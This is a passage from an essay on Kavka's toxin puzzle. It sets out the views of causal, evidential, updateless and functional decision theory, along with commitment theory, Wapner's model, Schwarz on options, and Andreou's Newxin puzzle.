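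Greene thinks the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about which variable an experiment should change. The toxin puzzle raises the same question. A researcher could wait until after the scan and randomly assign people to drink or refuse, in which case the refusers end up 10 units better off. Alternatively, the researcher could assign people decision theories in the evening and let them deliberate. Those whose theory recommends drinking then average 980 units, and the others average 10.

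Greene prefers the second experiment. Weakness, false beliefs and bad luck can all prevent a person from getting what she wants, but it would be odd if her rationality did too. In his idealised tests, Greene therefore gives everyone accurate beliefs and unlimited time to calculate, and then asks which theory leads to the best results.

Under this approach, a correlation between drinking and wealth is not enough to make drinking rational. With the temperament scanner, assigning someone a different theory in the evening would not change her brain rhythm, so a theory that recommended drinking would only make her ill. Greene reasons the same way about the smoking lesion. The approach therefore agrees with functional decision theory about both scanners, on the causal ground that adopting a theory before midnight can cause the payment.

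The second experiment does not by itself show that an agent who has already been paid should drink. Greene has to add that an act is rational if the most successful theory recommends it. This is the third premise with theories in place of policies. Greene accepts that someone who cares only about the effects of acts can consistently reject this premise and admit that rational people sometimes end up worse off.

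One could also support the premise by requiring a sound theory to endorse its own use, which causal theory does not do on the evening of the offer. Wells thinks such failures are unsurprising when a person expects to become irrational, lose information or change her values. Evidential theory fails in the example with the light even though the agent expects none of these things, and Wells counts this as a further worry about it. But Kavka's agent expects none of them either, so causal theory seems to have the same fault in the toxin puzzle.

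A causal theorist can reply that her theory selects her act in the afternoon but also leads her at midnight to expect that act, and that she misses the prize because of that expectation. A theory can be right about which acts are best and still be harmful to believe, much as a correct account of insomnia might keep an anxious reader awake. This reply is coherent, but it requires the causal theorist to separate the theory that is true from the one a person should want to follow, even when that person would apply the true theory without error.

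The result of the test also depends on when it is applied. Causal theory endorses itself by the afternoon. Updateless theory endorses itself at both times, but only because it keeps using the beliefs she had before the scan. This result won't persuade someone who doubts that those beliefs should still guide her.

### The 2026 exchange

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reopened the dispute with *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). Besides objecting to the theory's impossible suppositions, the post describes a case that closely resembles the toxin puzzle. In it, everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor that is right 99.9% of the time simulates the agent and wakes her only if it predicts that, thirty years later, she will painfully cut off her own leg for no benefit. Functional decision theory implies that she should cut off the leg, even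 though she has already been awake for thirty years.

If a million dollars replaces waking up and a day's illness replaces losing the leg, the result is the open-account toxin puzzle with a modelling scanner. The argument for drinking the toxin does not depend on the illness being mild, as long as the prize is worth more than the sacrifice, though the mildness may make drinking easier to accept.

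The post also discusses MacAskill's best-known example, Bomb, from *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent chooses between a right-hand box that costs $100 and a left-hand box that is free. A predictor with an error rate of one in a trillion trillion put a bomb in the left-hand box if it expected her to take the right. Under functional decision theory, she should still take the left-hand box after learning that the bomb is there, even though she will burn to death. MacAskill defends the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who is certain of the outcome of each option should choose the best outcome. Kavka's agent violates this principle if she drinks after seeing her balance.

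Supporters of functional theory reply that Bomb describes an almost impossible mistake and that the policy does well in every other case. Like the defence of Alice's threat, this reply could help an unpaid agent who drinks but not a paid one, because the paid agent violates the principle whenever everything goes as planned. She has to argue instead that if she were someone who followed the principle, she would probably not have the money.

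Some functional decision theorists add that the agent cannot know whether she is the real person or the predictor's simulation. Bentham's Bulldog answers that she knows she is conscious, that the simulation need not be, and that a selfish simulation would not care what happened to the real person. The simulation argument applies to the toxin puzzle only if the scanner works by modelling the agent. Kavka's scanner reads her intention, so there is no model she could be. With a modelling scanner, she should drink even under causal decision theory if she cares about the real person's money and thinks there is more than about a 1% chance that she is the model, because the model's choice causes the payment.

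Bentham's Bulldog also argues that functional theory does not always make people richest. In the smoking lesion, evidential agents avoid smoking, and nonsmokers are healthier on average. Likewise, under the temperament scanner, people who drink the toxin have usually won more often than those who refuse, but the agent should still refuse according to functional theory. Its supporters therefore cannot rely on average wealth alone. They need something like Greene's second experiment, which counts only the wealth that a theory brings about.

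*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a reply to the post, defends comparing decision theories only in cases where agents know what situation they may be in, including what simulations of them exist, and where predictors may respond to their actions but not to their decision theory. Without these limits, any theory can win. Schwarz's example of Newcomb's Revenge favours causal agents. In an opposite case, Newcomb's Apology, the box is filled for people who would take one box in the original problem, which favours functional agents. The two cases cancel out if they have equal weight.

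The same method applies to the rival billionaire who pays people for being disposed to refuse Kavka's toxin. Another billionaire might pay people for being disposed to drink it. If the agent thinks the two are equally likely, their offers cancel out, and Kavka's own offer makes drinking the better policy. But equal likelihood is an assumption about the world, and an agent with reason to expect more billionaires of the first kind should reject it.

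A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* suggests that causal theory is about which act is most rational in a given situation, while functional theory is about which decision algorithm is most rational across all situations. A rational algorithm may then produce an irrational act without contradiction. Another commenter found it confusing that people who do not want to die in the desert would defend a theory that leaves them there. In the toxin puzzle, the first commenter's distinction means that the agent who drinks can be called rational and her drinking irrational, but she still has to decide in the afternoon which kind of rationality to act on.

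### Commitment to one's past self

Another proposal treats the second question as the subject of a separate theory, called commitment theory. Decision theory would still cover which act is rational, while commitment theory would cover what people would have done well to commit themselves to in advance. A person then makes one general commitment, to do in every situation whatever it would have been best to have committed to. She acts much as an agent following functional decision theory would, but she drinks the toxin out of something like loyalty to her past self and need not claim that drinking is rational or that it affects the past.

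If Kavka's agent had made this commitment before she met the billionaire, she could expect to drink, and so could form the intention and receive 980 on average. The contract does not forbid a habit of keeping commitments to oneself. But it is difficult to explain why she would keep the commitment in the afternoon. If loyalty to it is worth more than 10 units to her, causal theory already recommends drinking, but Kavka excluded people like her. If loyalty is worth less than that, something other than her values must make her keep the commitment, and she resembles Schwarz's automaton, which carries out a plan without making a decision.

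She might also reason that breaking the commitment once would make it harder to rely on later. If the commitment is likely to earn her more than 10 units over the rest of her life, preserving it is an ordinary causal reason to drink. This reason disappears if the commitment could be of no use to her after the toxin. An agent who reaches the afternoon without having made the commitment lacks even this reason, because making it then would be too late to affect the scan.

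## What the toxin puzzle adds to Newcomb's problem

Most arguments for and against drinking the toxin come from writing about Newcomb's problem and need little changed except the names. This suggests that Kavka's puzzle may just be a more vivid version of the older problem.

### The case that it adds nothing

The payoffs match exactly once we add 10 units to every outcome. This raises the expected utility of every act by 10, so it doesn't change how the acts compare.

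| Toxin puzzle, with 10 units added | Paid | Not paid |
|---|---|---|
| Drink | 1,000 | 0 |
| Refuse | 1,010 | 10 |

This is the table for Newcomb's problem with a small prize of 10 units, where drinking the toxin corresponds to leaving the small prize. The chances of payment also match if everyone does what they intended. If the agent can see whether the money is in the account, each theory's verdict is the same as in the version with transparent boxes. Causal and evidential decision theory recommend refusing the toxin and taking both boxes. Updateless and functional decision theory recommend drinking it and leaving the $1,000, provided that the scanner's reading depends on the agent's decision in the same way as the predictor's forecast.

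In *Rationality and Success*, Greene (2013) finds this structure in three cases that philosophers had discussed separately. The first is Parfit's hitchhiker. The second, which Gauthier took from David Hume, concerns two farmers whose crops ripen at different times. The second farmer will help with the first harvest only if he expects help in return, but once the first farmer's crops are in, the first farmer gains nothing by returning the help. In the third, from the philosopher John Broome, a wolf in a narrow pass will let a shepherd's flock through in exchange for the juiciest lamb, which the shepherd is to hand over once the flock is safe. Greene gives all three the same stakes, $1,000,000 against $1,000, and the same chances of getting the $1,000,000, 90% for those who would pay and 10% for those who would not. This makes them a single case, a Newcomb problem with the million-dollar box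 already open.

Parfit assumed that other people could detect the agent's beliefs, Gauthier her dispositions, and Broome her intentions. Greene argues that all three mistook a means of prediction for the prediction itself. For example, a wolf that wants a lamb cares about the shepherd's present intention only as a guide to what he will do.

In *A Unified Pyrrhonian Resolution of the Toxin Problem, the Surprise Examination*, Goldstein and Cave group the toxin puzzle and Newcomb's problem with the surprise examination, in which pupils seem able to prove that their teacher cannot give them an unexpected exam next week. They treat all three as games in which someone tries to win a jackpot, and hold that none has a "reasoned escape". This claim is much stronger than saying that the payoffs match. Every theory considered so far would reject it for the afternoon of the toxin puzzle, because each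 recommends a definite act then.

But Greene doesn't consider Kavka's original story a Newcomb problem, because the billionaire doesn't care whether anyone drinks. It would become one if he paid people based on a prediction, made at midnight, that they would drink. Greene argues that in Kavka's version, someone who always chooses the best available act is at no disadvantage. If she could choose before midnight whether to intend to drink, she would choose to have the intention, and after midnight she would choose to drop it. Greene concludes that the puzzle is useful for studying intentions but irrelevant to which decision theory does best.

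This argument assumes that the agent can choose to intend to drink the toxin, but she has no such choice in Kavka's story. She would have it if she had the pill described earlier. Without the pill, what she can intend depends on what she expects herself to do, so a prediction matters after all, and she is the one making it. Greene discusses a case of this kind, in which a runner who can't face her usual four laps of the park makes a deal with herself to run only three. If she foresees that after three laps she will think it best to run the fourth, the deal does not motivate her and she gets no exercise. Greene classes this as an open Newcomb problem in which one person is both the predictor and the person predicted. Kavka's puzzle has the same form for anyone who cannot intend what she expects not to do. Whether it belongs in the family of Newcomb problems therefore depends on whether she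 can simply choose to intend to drink, a question that does not arise about taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

### Whether intending is an option

Wapner's mathematical model shows what can go wrong when intending counts as a free choice. The person chooses whether to intend to drink the toxin and whether to tell the truth about that intention. In Wapner's example, the prize, *M*, is $1,000,000 and the cost of the illness, *T*, is $100,000. The lie detector catches a lie with probability *P*<sub>sen</sub> = 0.8 and accepts a true statement with probability *P*<sub>spec</sub> = 0.9.

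| Choice | Expected payoff | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Intend to drink and say so | *P*<sub>spec</sub>*M* − *T* | $800,000 |
| Intend to drink and deny it | *P*<sub>sen</sub>*M* − *T* | $700,000 |
| Intend not to drink and say so | *M* − *P*<sub>spec</sub>*M* | $100,000 |
| Intend not to drink and claim the opposite | *M* − *P*<sub>sen</sub>*M* | $200,000 |

Denying a real intention can still win the prize, because the billionaire infers the intention from the lie. The best choice is to intend to drink and say so. More generally, intending to drink is better if *T* is less than (*P*<sub>sen</sub> + *P*<sub>spec</sub> − 1)*M*, which is $700,000 here.

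Wapner calls this optimum irrational, because a person who knows she will have no reason to drink cannot honestly intend to drink. Only the lower two rows are available to her, and the better one is worth $200,000.

Wapner's model has no separate choice about drinking. It subtracts *T* from the payoff of everyone who intends to drink, as if they were all certain to do it. Adding the choice would make the result worse, because a person who intended to drink, said so and then refused would expect $900,000. The best plan in the model would then be the one that Kavka's agent found to be self-defeating. In both versions, the mistake is to pick the best combination of intention, statement and act without asking whether a person could bring it about by choosing it.

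One could correct the model by deleting the rows that the agent cannot choose, but which rows those are depends on what is rational in the afternoon. The top two rows should go if refusing is rational, because a clear-headed agent would then expect to refuse, and stay if drinking is rational, because she would then expect to drink. A decision theory normally ranks a given list of options, but here what it implies about the afternoon helps determine which options the agent has at midnight. This does not happen in the standard Newcomb's problem, where she can take one box or two whichever theory is correct.

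In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) asks what an agent's options are in general. As a first approximation, people can do whatever some available decision would bring about, and a decision is available if they would make it given suitably different beliefs and desires. Believing that Sydney is the capital of Australia is not an option in this sense, because although different evidence might lead someone to believe it, nobody can do so just by deciding to. Kavka similarly thought that intentions are only partly under voluntary control.

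On this definition, however, deciding to drink the toxin seems available, since someone who believed in backward causation would decide to drink it. Intending to drink would then be an option, and by far the best one, so causal theory would recommend it at midnight. The definition leaves out what stops Kavka's agent, which is that her decisions about drinking depend on what she thinks of drinking, and the prize gives her a reason only to decide to drink, not to drink.

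Some decision theorists propose that options are always inner events, such as intending, deciding or trying. Schwarz sees the attraction of this view, since nobody can be completely sure that her arm will rise when she decides to raise it. If raising it were itself an option, that option would guarantee that she is not paralysed, which would wrongly count in its favour. People also sometimes make a decision just to have made it, as when someone anxious about a choice settles it to stop worrying. The prize in the toxin puzzle is likewise for the decision, not the act. But unlike the worrier, who can pick something she is content to do, Kavka's agent has to decide on an act that she will have good reason to avoid.

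Schwarz nevertheless denies that intentions can serve as options in general. A marksman has voluntary control over thousands of slightly different ways of holding a rifle, and ordinary descriptions of his intentions are too coarse to distinguish them. People can also be unsure what they have decided, or whether they have the willpower to decide it.

In Schwarz's alternative, an option is a bare label in the agent's mind for an internal state that controls her behaviour. She learns from experience what tends to follow when she selects it. A robot, for instance, might learn that a motor command moves it left 80% of the time and leaves it in place 20% of the time. In Kavka's story, this suggests treating the intention as a possible result of what the agent chooses at midnight. The earlier calculation about gritting her teeth already did this, because she chose only the effort and the intention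 followed with probability *t*. If *t* is close to zero for a clear-headed causal agent, she has an ordinary decision problem in which no option is likely to win the prize.

Schwarz accepts that in practice we can list "deciding to eat a berry" as an option when it matters what someone decides. But the theory is meant only for agents who have full control over their decisions. Schwarz's exception is a person whom a demon will strike down as soon as she is about to decide to turn left. No demon interferes with Kavka's agent, but if she cannot decide to drink because she sees no reason to, she also lacks full control over that decision. A table that lists the intention to drink as an option would then misdescribe her problem, even if its arithmetic is correct.

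### What a policy theory assumes about intention

Updateless theory compares policies such as "drink always" and "never drink". An agent who accepts the theory sees a reason to drink and so can expect to do it, which removes one obstacle to intending to drink. But "drink always" is worth 980 only if she has that intention at midnight, so the theory might still seem to assume the step that Kavka's agent finds so difficult.

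The theory does not guarantee that she will form the intention, though. Let *i* be the probability that she has the intention at midnight if her policy is to drink, and suppose she would never have it if her policy were to refuse. The policy of drinking then gives her a 0.01 + 0.98*i* chance of payment. If she is convinced *i* is zero, drinking cannot improve her chances, so updateless theory recommends refusing. She then expects to refuse, so she cannot form the intention and, as she expected, lacks it at midnight.

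Only an extreme doubt would have this effect. With the lenient scanner, which accepts a conditional intention to drink only if paid, drinking becomes the better policy once *i* exceeds about 1 in 10,000. With the strict scanner, *i* has to exceed about 1%. People can usually intend to do something when they expect to do it by choice and know why, so the assumption is safe for most of them. But the theory still has to assume this fact about human psychology. Someone who never made up her mind about anything until the last moment would gain nothing from a policy of drinking, however well she understood the argument for it. Newcomb's predictor could still reward her for being likely to take one box, because it only needs to forecast her choice.

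### Whether a reliable scanner leaves the choice open

In the LessWrong discussion about deciding in advance, one commenter argued that Kavka's story contradicts itself. For the scanner to work, the afternoon's decision must already be settled at midnight, but the argument against drinking assumes that it is not. The commenter compared the puzzle to the question with which Bertrand Russell exposed a contradiction in Gottlob Frege's logic, and thought the puzzle called for a limit on self-knowledge. The limit would have to rule out the scanner but allow the kinds of self-knowledge that people evidently have.

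The scanner detects a state that the agent is in at midnight, so it can work before her afternoon decision is settled. Its reading can be correct even if she changes her mind at breakfast, which the billionaire tells her she is free to do.

The argument against drinking does not require the decision to be unsettled either. Its premise is that refusing is better by 10 units whether or not she has won, and this remains true if someone could already predict what she will do. She does need to have a choice, but Schwarz explains why this is compatible with being predictable. A person who falls out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever she believes or wants, whereas a hiker at a junction goes left or right depending on her beliefs and desires. This dependence gives the hiker the kind of control that decision theory needs. Computer scientists apply the theory to artificial agents whose behaviour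 they can predict from the program and its inputs.

We can show that the story is consistent by describing agents who fit it without contradiction. A causal agent deliberates until midnight and forms no intention to drink, the scanner correctly finds none, and she doesn't drink the toxin the next afternoon. A more changeable person sincerely intends to drink, wins the million and then changes her mind. If Kavka is right about intentions, the story rules out only certain agents, such as someone who clearly foresees that she will refuse and yet intends to drink.

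The objection has more force against a scanner that predicts the act. If it never made mistakes, nobody would win the money and then refuse to drink, so the outcome worth 1,000 units would never occur. An agent who had won and was considering whether to leave the toxin, as she apparently could, would be considering something that the description of the case excludes. The transparent Newcomb problem raises the same difficulty when the predictor is infallible. Kavka's version avoids it even with a perfect scanner, because people can abandon an intention after the scanner has correctly detected it. The toxin puzzle is therefore a cleaner case for asking whether to follow through, since we can ask this without supposing that the machine has made a mistake.

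### The Newxin puzzle

Kavka's agent learns about the offer before the scan, so she has time to make a plan. Several theories of rational choice depend on this opportunity to plan. *The Newxin puzzle* (Andreou 2008) addresses philosophers who want to revise the standard picture of practical rationality because it sometimes makes rational people less successful. Andreou constructs a new choice situation to argue that this approach leads to a more radical revision than the debate had suggested. Greene describes Newxin puzzles as open Newcomb problems in which the agent has no warning of the prediction.

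In a possible version with the toxin, a woman who has never heard of the billionaire wakes up to find a million dollars in her account and a vial of the toxin on her doorstep. She learns from a note that at midnight a scanner modelled how she would respond to finding the money, the vial and the note, and that the billionaire paid her because she drank the toxin in the model. She is free to drink it or not. She has made no plan or promise, and she had no intention to drink at midnight because she did not know there was anything to drink.

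| | Kavka's offer, account open | The same stakes without warning |
|---|---|---|
| Causal and evidential theory | Refuse | Refuse |
| McClennen's resolute choice | Drink | Refuse, since she never resolved to drink |
| Spohn's model of early decision | Drink | Drink only if she was committed all along without knowing it |
| Updateless and functional theory | Drink | Drink |

Resolute choosers win the million when they know about the offer in advance and usually miss it when they do not. Anyone who favours resolute choice because it makes people more successful therefore has a reason to recommend drinking in this case too. But then it would be rational for the woman to make herself ill to carry out a plan she never made. This departs much further from ordinary thinking about rationality than saying that people should stick to their decisions.

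The lack of warning also makes the updateless recommendation less secure. Kavka's agent can rank her policies by what she believed after reading the contract, because she read it before midnight. The woman with the vial has to use her beliefs from a time when she had no idea which billionaires she might meet. If she then thought she was at least as likely to meet the rival, who pays people who are disposed to refuse, as this one, refusing might be the better policy.

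Greene accepts a revision this large and proposes a rule called inceptive maximization. It recommends the act that belongs to the plan that would have had the highest expected utility "at the beginning", whether or not the agent ever considered that plan. Greene suggests that "the beginning" should mean the beginning of everything, because it would be arbitrary to treat a prediction made just before someone's birth differently from one made just after it.

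Evaluating a plan from a point after some of the predictions have been made can also give the wrong answer. Suppose one psychologist gives $1,000,000 to people she predicts will refuse a later offer of $1,000, and an earlier psychologist gave $1,000,000,000 to people he predicted would accept it. Both are right 90% of the time. Refusing looks better when evaluated between the two predictions, but before both, a plan to accept is worth about $900 million and a plan to refuse about $101 million.

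Andreou later returned to these cases in an essay for a collection on Newcomb's problem. According to the review *Newcomb's Problem* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Andreou asks whether it can ever be rational to choose an option one knows for certain is the worst available. The essay discusses the toxin and Newxin puzzles alongside Newcomb's problem and Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who repeatedly accepts money for a barely noticeable increase in pain and ends up wishing he had never started. Most contributors to the collection hold that rationality applies first to choices, while Andreou and Greene explore the view that it applies first to the dispositions behind them.

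Kavka's agent can defend drinking by appealing to her earlier decision to drink, which won her the million and which she is now carrying out. The woman with the vial made no such decision. If she should drink too, the reason must come from the disposition or policy that the scanner detected, and that reason would also apply to Kavka's agent, whether or not she remembered deciding anything.
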